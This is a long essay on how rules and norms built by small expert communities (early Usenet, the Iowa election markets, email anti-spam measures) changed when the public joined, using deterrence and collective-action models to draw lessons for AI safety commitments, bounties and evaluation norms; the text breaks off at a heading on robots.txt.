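# What Happens to Mechanisms Built by Small Expert Communities When the Public Joins, and What This Suggests for AI Safety

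## What do small expert communities build, and what makes it work?

Small groups of specialists invented many of the systems strangers now use to deal with one another online, such as discussion networks, markets that forecast elections, an encyclopedia anyone can edit, software anyone may copy and change, and digital money. The founders wrote their rules for a few dozen or a few hundred people, most of whom they knew or could easily find. When the public joined later, the same rules had to work among people who had never met.

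AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is at an earlier stage of the same process. In the 2020s its researchers helped to set up promises by AI companies, rewards for finding flaws, and customs for testing new models. More companies, people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) now take part in all of these. The older histories offer some evidence about what may happen next, but the effects are hard to separate because four changes usually came together: more people, more money, easier participation and less certainty about who was taking part.

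### Terms

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns many people's actions into one result, such as a price, an edited article, a vote or a payment. For example, the University of Iowa opened a market in 1988 whose rules turned the offers of about two hundred traders into a forecast of each presidential candidate's share of the vote.

A norm is an expectation about behaviour that people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than formal penalties. For example, Usenet was a discussion network that began among American universities in 1979. Steven Bellovin, one of its designers, recalls in *Netnews* (2023) that users came to think it rude to post the same message to several groups, although the designers had deliberately included that feature.

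A sanction is a penalty, such as criticism, exclusion or a fine, that others impose on someone who breaks a rule or norm. For example, a university might close a student's computer account over abusive messages. An entry cost is the time, skill, money or reputation a person needs to take part. Joining Usenet in 1980 required a computer running the Unix operating system, a modem and somebody willing to pay the telephone bill.

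An expert community is a small group of specialists who share training and contacts and can mostly identify one another. Mass participation means that large numbers of people, companies or software agents take part without knowing the founders or one another. *Who Reports Using Polymarket?* (Huang and Dahlke, 2026) analysed a survey in which 15.7% of 1,000 American adults reported some use of Polymarket, an online betting market. Hardly any of those who reported using it can have met its founders.

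### Five histories

Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, graduate students at Duke University, conceived Usenet in 1979 and designed it with Bellovin, then a student at the nearby University of North Carolina. Its computers telephoned one another to pass on copies of messages. Bellovin expected it to carry one or two messages a day from 100 sites at most, and chose a numbering scheme to match. Usenet faded in the late 1990s, but the internet, where its users developed their etiquette, had 6 billion users in 2025, according to *Year in Review 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

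A prediction market trades contracts whose payout depends on a future event, so the price serves as a forecast. In *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) describe the Iowa market, which they ran as a research project during the 1988 presidential campaign. Each share in a candidate paid $2.50 multiplied by that candidate's fraction of the popular vote, so a price of $1.25 meant that traders expected the candidate to get 50% of the vote. The market had 192 traders, who put in a total of $4,967. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading commercial markets, had a combined trading volume of $53 billion in July 2026, up from $0.8 billion in July 2024 (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). Volume includes the same dollar each time it changes hands, so these sums are not directly comparable with the Iowa stakes.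 The survey figure for Polymarket's users also needs some caution, because only 49% of the self-declared users answered a basic civics question correctly, against 82.5% of the others, and some of that gap may come from people who clicked through the questionnaire without reading it.

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia in January 2001 as a sideline to Nupedia, an encyclopedia whose expert reviewers approved only about two dozen articles before it closed. The first contributors were mostly people already involved with Nupedia. Since then, millions of people have edited Wikipedia.

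Open-source software is software whose authors publish its code and let anyone use, change and pass it on. Programmers had shared code informally for decades before Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, announced the Linux operating system on Usenet in 1991 as a hobby project. Around 2,000 developers now contribute to each new version of its core, and billions of people depend on it through their Android phones, mostly without knowing.

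Cryptocurrency is digital money that a network of computers tracks in a shared record, with no bank in charge. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described the first one, Bitcoin, to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts in 2008 and launched it in January 2009. Industry estimates put the number of owners today at several hundred million, but these are rough because one person can hold any number of accounts.

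### What a small group supplies without writing it down

According to Bellovin's *The Early History of Usenet* (2019), Usenet's founders considered ways to prove who had sent a message but built none, because they thought false security would be worse than no security. Public-key cryptography, which lets a sender sign a message in a way that others can check, already existed, and Unix came with some code for it. But the founders knew no way to establish which key belonged to which site. They then considered having each computer vouch for its immediate neighbours, but saw that a forger could claim to be several steps away. Any knowledgeable user could also send commands to the next machine without going through the Usenet program.

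People still behaved tolerably well for some years. Bellovin's explanation is that the users were mostly computer science students and employees of large, technically sophisticated companies, and that a school or an employer could discipline anyone who went too far. People could find out who a member was, whatever the software allowed. As evidence, he points to B-news, a later version of the software, which let users cancel posts with control messages that were easy to forge. This weakness was no secret. When Bellovin interviewed at Bell Labs in 1982, Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, opened by calling B-news "a tool of the devil". Yet large-scale abuse of cancellations came only much later. Something outside the software was restraining people, although the network's size may explain part of the good behavior, since a small network contains few troublemakers.

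Members of a small group also expect to meet again. In *The Early History of Usenet, Part VII* (2019), Bellovin recounts that on his first day at Bell Labs, late in 1982, a director three levels above him said, "Hi, Steve—I've seen your flames on Netnews." (Netnews was another name for Usenet, and a flame is an angry post.) A future employer might already have read a member's angry posts. The same expectation supported the network's finances. Duke's computers would phone any site as often as it liked if the site paid Duke back for the calls, which makes sense only if the site will still be there next month. Duke's computer science department, not the students, handled the bills.

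Joining took skill, which filtered the membership although nobody had planned it. The students at both universities could not simply buy the equipment that let a computer dial a telephone, so they built their own from a relay and an acoustic coupler, a device that held a telephone handset against a speaker and a microphone. Even having to change one setting so that a neighbouring machine could deliver news deterred enough sites that the designers offered other ways to deliver it. At Iowa the barrier was legal, and it was also unplanned. Forsythe and his colleagues wanted open enrolment, but the university's lawyers worried about gambling and securities law, so the market ran under a state provision for betting pools among employees, which confined it to the university community.

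The Iowa traders were not experts on elections. Students formed the largest group, many of them in business courses, and Forsythe and colleagues found that political sympathies biased the traders' judgement. The market still came within one percentage point of George Bush's winning margin. The researchers credit a minority they call marginal traders, who were relatively unbiased and consistently traded close to the price where the market settled. If they are right, a mechanism of this kind can work with many poorly informed participants as long as it has enough well-informed ones. One election is weak evidence for a general rule, but it counts against the idea that small communities succeed simply because every member is competent.

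Iowa traders had little money at stake, an average of roughly $25 each. The largest profit was $13.54, on an investment of $250, and the largest loss was $22.48. The small stakes mattered because the computer did not check whether the buyer and seller were the same person, so traders could sell shares to themselves. Such trades can create a false impression of activity or price in a large market, but traders at Iowa had almost nothing to gain from them.

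The university later opened its election markets to the world and limited stakes to between $5 and $500. During the 2000 campaign, a university press release carried by Newswise reported almost 4,000 accounts holding about $86,000. That was about twenty times as many participants as in 1988, with slightly less money each, at about $22 per account. Participation can evidently grow without an increase in money per person when stakes are capped. The university still describes the *Iowa Electronic Markets* as a market for research and teaching.

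Finally, founders settled odd cases by judgement. Usenet's designers said in its original public announcement that it would generally be easy to detect abuse and see who was responsible. They did not try to list the abuses, writing that "Experience will show what uses of the net are in fact abuses". To the question of who would be responsible when something bad happened, they answered "Not us!" and asked for suggestions. For years, users relied mainly on social pressure to deal with offensive posters, including a neo-Nazi who appeared very early. The Iowa researchers planned more carefully for one odd case they could foresee. Their market had a "Rest-of-Field" share covering every candidate without a share of their own, and they specified in advance how it would split if a new major candidate emerged. They never had to use the rule. The Iowa rule is a very small instance of formalisation,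 which means replacing judgement and unwritten norms with written rules, offices and automatic enforcement.

Most of what is known about Usenet's early social order comes from Bellovin, a participant writing some forty years later. He finds it hard to say now whether the designers worried about trolling. His account of the technical choices is detailed and credible. His claim that schools and employers kept order is a plausible interpretation from someone who was there, but he doesn't count how often they stepped in.

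### Three institutions from AI safety

AI safety began as a similar expert community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that very capable AI might destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned those worries into a technical research programme. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, brought in many of the field's members and gave them a shared sense of what mattered.

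AI safety was a tiny field when it set up its institutions. Estimates from 2022 put it at about 400 people worldwide, with a possible range of 200 to 1,000. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a 2025 count of 1,100. The charity thinks the true number is a few thousand, because the count covers only organisations that label their work AI safety. Benjamin Todd also says thousands rather than tens of thousands, though for the narrower problem of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, so the two estimates are hardly independent. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people, but that column is mainly about staffing at the AI companies. A range of 1,100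 to a few thousand seems fair, and even the upper end would be about the size of a single large conservation charity.

The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, helped start all three institutions, which suggests how close-knit the field was.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company isn't legally required to make or keep. Seven companies, most of them frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time, made the first joint set at the White House in July 2023. Sixteen signed a further set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and about twenty have now signed. The center's testing team promoted an idea found in many of these promises, that a company should say in advance which dangerous abilities in a model would require it to add safeguards or stop.

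A bounty is a reward offered to anyone who finds a flaw or solves a stated problem. In early 2022 the center offered prizes for ideas on one theoretical question, how to get an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid outsiders for finding ways around their models' safeguards. Participation was at first mostly by invitation.

Evaluation norms are expectations that a developer will check a new model for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders check too, and publish the results. The center's testing team, then a handful of people, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The team later separated from the center and became METR, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices). Government institutes and private firms now do similar work.

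"Mass participation" means very different things across these cases. Wikipedia gained millions of editors, most of them strangers to its founders. Linux gained a few thousand contributors and an enormous number of people who rely on their work. The AI commitments gained a handful of companies, all easy to identify and with legal departments, and what changed is how much money depends on whether they keep their promises. Evaluation has gained organisations, but still few enough that their staff know one another. Bounties have gained both people and AI agents, and the agents can submit reports all night and aren't accountable to a school or an employer.

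## Why might growth change a mechanism that worked?

If Bellovin is right, Usenet's early users behaved well because a university or an employer could find out who they were and punish them. A simple inequality expresses that explanation. A person who weighs costs and benefits will keep a norm when

g < q × S

where g is the gain from breaking the norm, q is the chance that others will identify and punish the person, and S is what the person would then lose, which may be money, a job, friends or a good name.

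Suppose a person gains 10 by breaking a norm and loses 200 if punished. In a small group with a 50% chance of punishment, the expected loss is 0.5 × 200 = 100, and the norm holds. If the chance drops to 1%, the expected loss is 2 and the norm fails, even though the penalty and people's character haven't changed. The break-even chance is the gain divided by the penalty, here 5%. The group could therefore lose almost nine-tenths of its ability to catch offenders before this person had any reason to act differently, so a norm may look healthy until shortly before it fails.

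The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more satisfaction from it than from other uses of their time. He gave the expected satisfaction as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence (including any thrill), f the punishment expressed in money, and U a function that turns income into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, U is simply income and the formula becomes Y − pf. Ignoring other uses of the person's time, the offence is worth committing when Y is greater than pf, which is the same inequality as above with different letters.

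Under the inequality, halving q is as bad as halving S. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of punishment matters more than its size, and he admitted that no prominent theory explained why. If they are right, the inequality understates the damage when a community can no longer tell who did what. In principle, a group could make up for a low q with a harsher penalty. At q = 1%, deterring a gain of 10 takes a penalty above 1,000. States can impose penalties like that, but a discussion group's worst punishment is usually expulsion, and the offender then loses no more than membership was worth.

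### Four changes and their symptoms

More people can lower q, because the same few enforcers must watch a larger crowd. Growth also brings in more beginners, who break norms by accident. If numbers alone are the cause, most breaches should be accidental, and breaches should rise and fall with the rate at which newcomers arrive.

More money raises g, even if no new members join. With q at 50% and S at 200, the norm holds until g passes 100, after which even a founder has a reason to cheat. The symptoms are deliberate, skilful breaches, some by veterans, whose frequency rises and falls with the size of the prize.

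When participation takes less effort or money, poor attempts become worthwhile. An entry with a 10% chance of winning 20 is worth 2 on average, so it makes no sense to spend 5 preparing it, but almost anyone would spend 0.1. The same calculation applies to sending a doubtful report to a bounty. Contributions per person should rise and their average quality should fall, even if everyone obeys the rules. If reviewers then fall behind, q falls as well.

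Weaker identity lowers both q and S. If a banned member can open a new account for 5, a ban costs them at most 5, which is less than the gain of 10 even if the group catches every offender. Ford and Strauss (2008) blame disposable online identities rather than anonymity itself, since an anonymous person can still have a lasting reputation to lose. Disposable identities also allow Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many participants to gain extra votes, money or influence.

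*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how disposable names affect a large group. Players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get 0. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the victim with −1. Some players leave after every round, new ones replace them, and anyone can look up the record attached to a name. With permanent names, everyone can cooperate by following the rule that a player cheats only someone who broke the rule in the previous round. Breaking the rule by cheating a cooperator gains a player 1 extra point now but loses them 2 in the next round, when they get −1 instead of 1, if they are still playing. The expected loss is therefore 2 multiplied by the chance of staying, which is at least as large as the gain as long as no more than half the players leave each round.

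When a new name is free, a cheat can return looking like a newcomer, and S falls to zero. Friedman and Resnick proved that a large group containing a few malicious players, or players who occasionally make mistakes, cannot then do much better than to treat all newcomers badly for a while. This discourages cheats from taking new names, but it also hurts honest newcomers. They describe how a hoaxer who claimed to be a 15-year-old girl deceived an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards, members gave a coordinator information to show that they were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. An entry fee would also work, because a banned person would have to pay it again, but it would exclude people for whom membership is worth little. Cheap participation and weak identity therefore overlap, because whatever a person must give up to join is part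 of what they lose when banned.

Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that the desire for esteem disciplines even people who use pseudonyms, although they grant that someone can abandon a name with a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay users make an effort to collect favourable comments. A pseudonym with ten years of good work behind it may be worth more to its owner than the gain from any one breach.

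| Change | Effect on the inequality | Symptoms to look for |
|---|---|---|
| More people | q falls unless enforcement grows too | Accidental breaches; neglected upkeep; trouble that follows the rate of arrival |
| More money | g rises | Deliberate breaches, by veterans too; trouble that follows the size of the prize |
| Cheaper participation | Attempts cost less; q falls if reviewers fall behind | More contributions per person, many of them poor |
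| Weaker identity | q and S both fall | Banned people who return; one person counted as many; distrust of honest newcomers |

The changes can also together break a norm that would survive any one of them. With g = 10, q = 50% and S = 200 as before, the expected loss is 100, which still deters if the gain triples to 30. If q drops to 10% instead, the expected loss falls to 20, which still exceeds the gain of 10. If both happen, the gain of 30 exceeds the expected loss of 20 and the norm fails, so neither the money nor the crowd alone explains the failure. The Iowa markets help separate the two effects because capped stakes let the number of traders grow without a rise in the money per trader.

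### Who does the upkeep?

Catching and correcting offenders benefits everyone, including those who don't help. That invites free riding, or leaving the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common benefit unless someone forces them or separately rewards those who help. He claimed this holds even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose principles for managing shared resources offer one way to avoid this problem, notes that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

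Olson's condition is that one member will provide a shared benefit alone if F > C / V, where F is that member's fraction of the group's total gain, C is the cost and V is the total gain. Suppose good moderation of a discussion group is worth 100 to each member and costs 5 per member. With ten members, the total gain is 1,000 and the cost is 50. Each member's fraction is 10%, which is above the required 5%, so any of them would gain by doing the whole job. With 100 members, the cost is 500 and each member still gains only 100, so no single member will do the work, even though the group as a whole would gain 10,000.

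Olson made an exception for groups with a few large members. Suppose that one of the hundred members is a company whose business depends on the discussions, and that moderation is worth 2,000 to it. The company will pay the whole 500, and the other 99 members will benefit for free. Olson called this a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group still gets less moderation than it would like, because the company won't pay for more once the extra is worth less to it than it costs.

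Groups between these sizes are small enough for members to notice when one of them stops contributing. The others may then stop too, and fear of this may or may not keep everyone contributing. Olson thought that theory could not settle the outcome. The twenty or so companies that have signed the AI safety commitments are probably such a group.

Olson answered the objection that people aren't so selfish. Friends can shame someone who doesn't contribute, but he thought this worked mainly in groups small enough for members to meet face to face, or in large groups made up of such small ones. He also argued that even a selfless person might see no point in a contribution too small to help anyone, and compared such a contribution to trying to hold back a flood with a pail.

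Olson noted in a footnote that a large group will still get some of a good if one person can provide it alone with little money or effort, and providing it takes no more when millions of others use it. He called this case "surely empirically trivial", but software now comes close to it. A programmer who writes a tool for personal use spends the same effort whether ten people or ten million copy it. But answering questions, checking other people's changes and removing abuse take more work as users multiply. Read this way, Olson's theory predicts that growing communities will go on producing things but run short of people to look after them.

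### Who teaches the newcomers?

The deterrence inequality does not apply to people who have never heard of the norm. A student who joined Usenet without knowing that it was rude to post to several groups did not weigh the risk of punishment.

Suppose a community has 100 experienced members, each able to correct three beginners a month, so it can absorb 300 arrivals a month. If 200 come, all of them learn and can soon teach others. If 1,000 come, 700 learn from one another, and the next arrivals copy them. On this account, the speed of growth matters more than the final size. A group that takes ten years to reach a million members might keep its customs, while one that doubles in a month might lose them.

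NoSleep, a group for horror stories on the discussion site Reddit, had more than 240,000 subscribers in May 2014, when Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically. Its membership doubled in under a month. The group's central norm was that commenters had to treat every story as true, so even writing "nice story" broke the rules. For *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill interviewed 12 participants, who thought the group had come through without serious damage. About a dozen moderators agreed on a common line in a private forum. Ordinary members voted offending comments down until they disappeared, software flagged obvious breaches, and the comment box displayed a reminder of the rules. These measures let each experienced member handle more beginners.

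After the influx, the moderators tightened the rules and explicitly barred supernatural stories. This annoyed some established writers, and one interviewee said he now contributed less. Only one of the 12 interviewees described himself as a former member, so the study had little evidence from people the change had driven out, as Kiene and colleagues acknowledge.

Newcomers also change the groups they join, though less than the groups change them. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of vocabulary in 112 Reddit communities. In one, newcomers fully adopt the group's language; in another, they keep the language of the groups they came from; the third mixes the two. The mixed model predicted unseen comments slightly better than full adoption, and both did far better than no adoption. Word choice is only a rough stand-in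 for obedience to norms, though, and every community in the main sample had reached 10,000 subscribers within two years, so the study could not include any that failed before reaching that size.

It may also matter whether newcomers arrive individually or as a group, since people who arrive together bring their own norms and have less need to learn the existing community's. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) cites a study of mergers between guilds, the teams that players form in the online game *World of Warcraft*. The outcome of a merger depended partly on the newcomers' existing relationships and practices, and on whether the two guilds' cultures were compatible.

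### What happens when strangers read the numbers?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure people are rewarded for raising stops being a good measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who noticed the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. Members of a small group can often tell when a measure is misleading. Three researchers who designed a test remember which questions turned out to be easy, and discount a high score that rests on them. A buyer who sees only a ranking can't do this. Once buyers pay for rank, competition favors the cheapest way to raise the score, whether or not it improves what the score was supposed to track.

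NoSleep's popularity votes are a small example. Moderators told Kiene and colleagues that newcomers had started posting their stories as series to gain visibility and popularity. The votes still reflected what readers liked, but posting more often had become the way to collect more of them. The moderators limited everyone to one story every 24 hours.

Iowa's traders could sell shares to themselves but had no such reason to inflate the numbers. Money and strangers both contribute to this kind of failure. When it happens, we should see the published number improve while people who look closely at individual cases see no improvement.

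### Who ends up in charge?

A community that cannot rely on volunteers to enforce its norms may appoint people to do it. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Robert Michels argued that a few people come to run every organisation as it grows, a claim known as the "iron law of oligarchy". He had seen this happen as an active member of the German Social Democrats between 1902 and 1907.

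Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He argued that ten thousand members cannot meet often or settle every dispute themselves, so they choose delegates. At first the members control these delegates closely. Some early English unions picked them by lot or in rotation, and the chief of an Italian farm workers' league needed four-fifths of the votes to win election and a document signed by every member before negotiating over wages. As the work gets harder and requires knowledge of law, accounts and public speaking, the organisation trains and pays specialists. Of 141 students at the German party's school in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual labour. Members who once inspected the accounts now receive summary reports. They keep the right to dismiss their leaders but no longer know enough to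 use it.

The internet has removed some of these obstacles, since a website can poll ten thousand people in an afternoon, but it has not made those people willing to study the question first. Olson's reasoning explains why they often don't. A member who spends a month checking the leaders does all the work and gets only a small share of the benefit. Olson used the same point to explain why managers can run companies in their own interest when thousands of shareholders each own a tiny part.

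The claim needs some adjustment for the communities in this report, because a few people ran them from the start. Growth could not turn them from democracies into oligarchies, but it might change whether everyone else can still check and replace those few people. Signs of this would include leaders who stay for many years, salaries, and decisions that outsiders can no longer follow. This need not be bad for the members. NoSleep's interviewees said a small team with wide powers had saved the group, and described the team as fair.

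Michels also qualified his own law, writing that the labour movement produces "a certain number of free spirits" who keep questioning authority, and that better education makes members more able to control their leaders. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts "at least a tendency" for professional functionaries to dominate large parties. This weaker claim is safer because Michels's evidence came mostly from European socialist parties and trade unions of one period.

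### What growth adds

Growth can also help, because a larger group can know more. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how adding voters can make a majority more accurate. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong than right. With a 40% chance each, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Extra votes also add little when everyone relies on the same mistaken source. A market that relies on a well-informed minority, as Iowa's apparently did, can also gain from growth, because a larger crowd can include more well-informed traders.

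Larger groups may be better at gathering knowledge and smaller ones at acting on it. Olson reports John James's finding that the subgroups of a large bank that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. The bank's secretary said that committees should be small for action and relatively large for collecting points of view.

A larger group also has more unusual people. If one person in 10,000 would enjoy correcting other people's punctuation every evening, a club of 200 almost certainly has no such person, while a community of a million has about a hundred. Olson's example of equal members leaves this out, but his exception for members with a large stake suggests that it matters because growth makes it more likely that somebody cares enough to do the work alone, for pleasure or profit.

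Scrutiny improves with numbers in a similar way. If each reader has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw, ten readers together have about a 10% chance and 300 have about a 95% chance. The gain depends on readers actually looking, and each has a reason to free ride by leaving that to others. Looking also has to be easy. On NoSleep, reporting a comment took one click, and newcomers who had learned the rules could do it too. When newcomers do report, q can rise with the size of the crowd, provided that the moderators can keep up with the reports.

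## What happened to the early internet's rules when the public came online?

Usenet's founders shipped no authentication because they could not tell which cryptographic key belonged to which site. A 1978 bachelor's thesis at MIT had already described a solution, certificates, which are signed statements in which a trusted party vouches for the owner of a key. Bellovin writes that the founders had no way of knowing about the thesis and could not have run a certificate service anyway. Better cryptography would not have solved another problem, which he describes in *The Early History of Usenet, Part IX*, an essay on the website CircleID. Cryptography enforces policies, and the founders did not know what the policies should be or who should enforce them.

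Nobody settled that question later. The nearest thing Usenet had to a government was the Backbone Cabal, mainly the administrators whose machines relayed most of the traffic. They had influence because their employers paid the telephone bills. In 1987 they pushed through a reorganisation of Usenet's discussion groups, called newsgroups, and the Cabal broke up soon afterwards amid complaints that it lacked legitimacy. Users also voted on whether to create new newsgroups, but Bellovin says these votes were easy to abuse.

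For almost fifteen years these gaps did little damage. On 1 April 1984 Piet Beertema, an administrator in Amsterdam, forged a post in which the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko announced that his country had joined Usenet, and anyone with similar skills could have done something worse.

### Cancel messages and the first mass advertisement

Control messages in B-news, the 1981 version of the software, were posts that instructed each receiving machine to do something, such as create a newsgroup or delete an earlier post. People were supposed to delete only their own posts, but the software checked only the sender's stated name.

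On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married immigration lawyers in Phoenix, advertised help with the US green card lottery in more than 5,000 newsgroups. They posted a separate copy in each, so someone who read ten of the groups saw it ten times. Users sent so many complaints that they crashed the computers of the couple's internet provider, and the provider closed the account. Canter and Siegel said the advertisement had earned them over $100,000, and wrote a book on how to do the same. Arnt Gulbrandsen, a Norwegian programmer, wrote a cancelbot, a program that automatically sent cancel messages for their later advertisements.

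Authentication would not have prevented this, because the lawyers wanted customers and so gave their real names. The chance of identification (part of q in the inequality g < q × S) was close to 100%. But the gain g had risen to a year's salary or more, and the penalty S had shrunk to the loss of an account they could replace for a few dollars a month. They had no university or employer to answer to. Bellovin writes in *The Early History of Usenet, Part VI* (2019) that wider access brought in people whom schools and employers could not pressure, which fits this case. A Tennessee court disbarred Canter partly because of the advertisement, but only three years later.

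Volunteers then used cancelbots against spam in general, which raised the question of who could decide what counted as spam. They answered it with a formula, the Breidbart index, which is a good early example of formalisation. The index took the square root of the number of newsgroups each copy of a message went to, and added the results. A message could be cancelled if its total reached 20 within 45 days. Twenty separate posts to one group each scored 20, as did one post sent to 400 groups at once. The index ignored what a message said, so cancellers could not easily use it as an excuse to silence opinions they disliked.

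Nothing forced people to follow the formula. As Bellovin puts it, "cancelbots were not available only to the righteous". In 1994 and 1995 someone cancelled posts that quoted the Church of Scientology's secret texts, and a lawyer for the church sent a control message to delete the newsgroup where its critics met. Many administrators responded by setting their machines to ignore such commands, which also made cancellation less useful against spam.

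Administrators had more success when they penalised providers rather than individuals. In August 1997 a group of them began cancelling every post from customers of UUNET, one of the largest internet providers, and stopped when it agreed, within about a week, to act against its spammers. Unlike an individual spammer, a provider could not open a new account elsewhere, and it had paying customers to lose.

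### Did September 1993 ruin Usenet?

Every September, new students got access to Usenet, broke its norms for a few weeks and then either learned them or left. According to a popular story, America Online (AOL), a commercial service for home users, connected its customers in September 1993, the newcomers never stopped arriving, and the old culture collapsed. People still call this the Eternal September.

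Driscoll (2023), in *Do we misremember Eternal September?*, established that AOL opened its Usenet gateway on 28 February 1994, not in September 1993. Dave Fischer had already joked in January 1994 that September 1993 would go down in history as "the September that never ended". Nobody in that discussion mentioned AOL, but participants recalled earlier alarms about gateways from CompuServe and FidoNet, which had been running since the late 1980s. Driscoll thinks the phrase originally referred to the general expansion and commercialisation of internet access.

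Complaints made before AOL's customers came online cannot be evidence of what those customers did. Mass access may still be to blame, though, because other companies were already connecting the public, perhaps faster than experienced users could teach the newcomers.

Some of the AOL users' bad manners came from their software. It made earlier messages hard to quote and did not show new posts immediately, so people posted them again. These breaches were accidental, unlike the green card advertisement, and a better program could have prevented them.

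Misconduct also existed long before 1993. Besides the early neo-Nazi, Bellovin recalls a man who, by the late 1980s, was posting in a newsgroup about raising children and claimed to be an officer of a pro-paedophilia organisation. The hostile reaction made him stop posting, but nothing could stop him from reading. The old methods of teaching newcomers were not gentle either. Fischer told Motherboard, "The problem was minimized through intimidation", and described his own memories of an enlightened Usenet as mostly "rose-tinting".

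The evidence of lasting harm is weak. Usenet did decline in the late 1990s, but Bellovin attributes this to more convenient alternatives on the web and to traffic that had outgrown most sites. Driscoll argues that Usenet failed the newcomers, who formed communities elsewhere. He cites newspaper reports of AOL users being called "morons", but does not count how many left because of it. A better test would compare how many long-standing members stopped posting before and after each gateway opened, and check whether the groups with the most newcomers lost the most members. The Reddit group NoSleep seems to have coped with its surge of newcomers, but it had moderators and software that most newsgroups lacked.

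### Email and its gatekeepers

Email had the same weakness, but it could not fade away because businesses came to depend on it. Under the 1982 standard for sending mail, the sending computer states who a message is from, and the receiving computer does not check. Many mail servers were also open relays, which accepted messages from any computer and passed them on to any address. Administrators did this as a courtesy to one another when connections often failed.

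In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, sent an unwanted advertisement to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the US military research network that preceded the internet. The agency that ran the network objected, and for years hardly anyone advertised there again.

By the mid-1990s a spammer could send one message and a list of a thousand recipients to a stranger's mail relay, which delivered the copies and hid the message's origin. Suppose one recipient in 100,000 buys something that brings in $50. A million messages then earn $500, so the spammer profits if sending them costs less than that. Postal advertisers could not have made a profit at that response rate. In this case the low cost of taking part caused most of the harm, because spammers needed only a small gain per message.

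The first effective response was the blocklist. In 1997 Paul Vixie, an internet engineer, began publishing a list of the numerical addresses of machines that sent or relayed spam. A receiving server can quickly check such a list through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and refuse mail from any address listed there. Messages from the open relays' own users began to bounce, and most administrators closed their relays. By common estimates, over half of mail servers were open relays in 1998 and fewer than 1% in 2002.

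Blocklists worked because they moved the penalty from anonymous spammers to administrators who had jobs to keep. They also gave a few private organisations the power to block other people's mail. Spamhaus, a blocklist operator based in Britain, listed a marketing company as a spammer. In 2006 the company won a default judgment of $11.7 million against Spamhaus in an American court, though the damages eventually fell to $3 on appeal.

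Spammers turned to hijacked home computers, which had no administrator to embarrass, and fraudsters imitated banks by forging their addresses. The industry then added three checks on the sender:

1. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes in DNS a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the sending machine is on the list. This fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding machine is not listed. SPF also checks a hidden return address, which can differ from the one the reader sees.
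2. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from the domain's DNS entry. The signature survives simple forwarding, but not changes to the signed text.
3. With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the domain in the visible "From" line must match the one that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner publishes an instruction for messages that fail, which is to deliver them, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

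DKIM solved the problem that had stopped Usenet's founders in 1979 by publishing a domain's key in DNS, the directory already used to look up the domain's address.

Yahoo showed in April 2014 how much power this gave large providers. To stop forgeries, it published a DMARC instruction to reject any message with a Yahoo sender address that failed the checks. Mailing lists commonly add a footer and resend messages from their own servers, so posts by Yahoo users failed both checks, and providers that followed the instruction bounced them. List operators around the world had broken no rule, but they had to change their software because Yahoo was too big to ignore. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required all three checks from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google and Yahoo also expect complaint rates to stay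 below 0.3%.

These checks establish which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest. A spammer can buy a new domain for about $10 and pass all three. Mail providers therefore distrust new domains, and legitimate senders have to build up their volume over several weeks. This is almost exactly what Friedman and Resnick's model predicts when new names are cheap. Email survived its growth, and anyone may still run a mail server, but whether its mail gets delivered depends largely on a few companies' private judgements of reputation.

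### robots.txt

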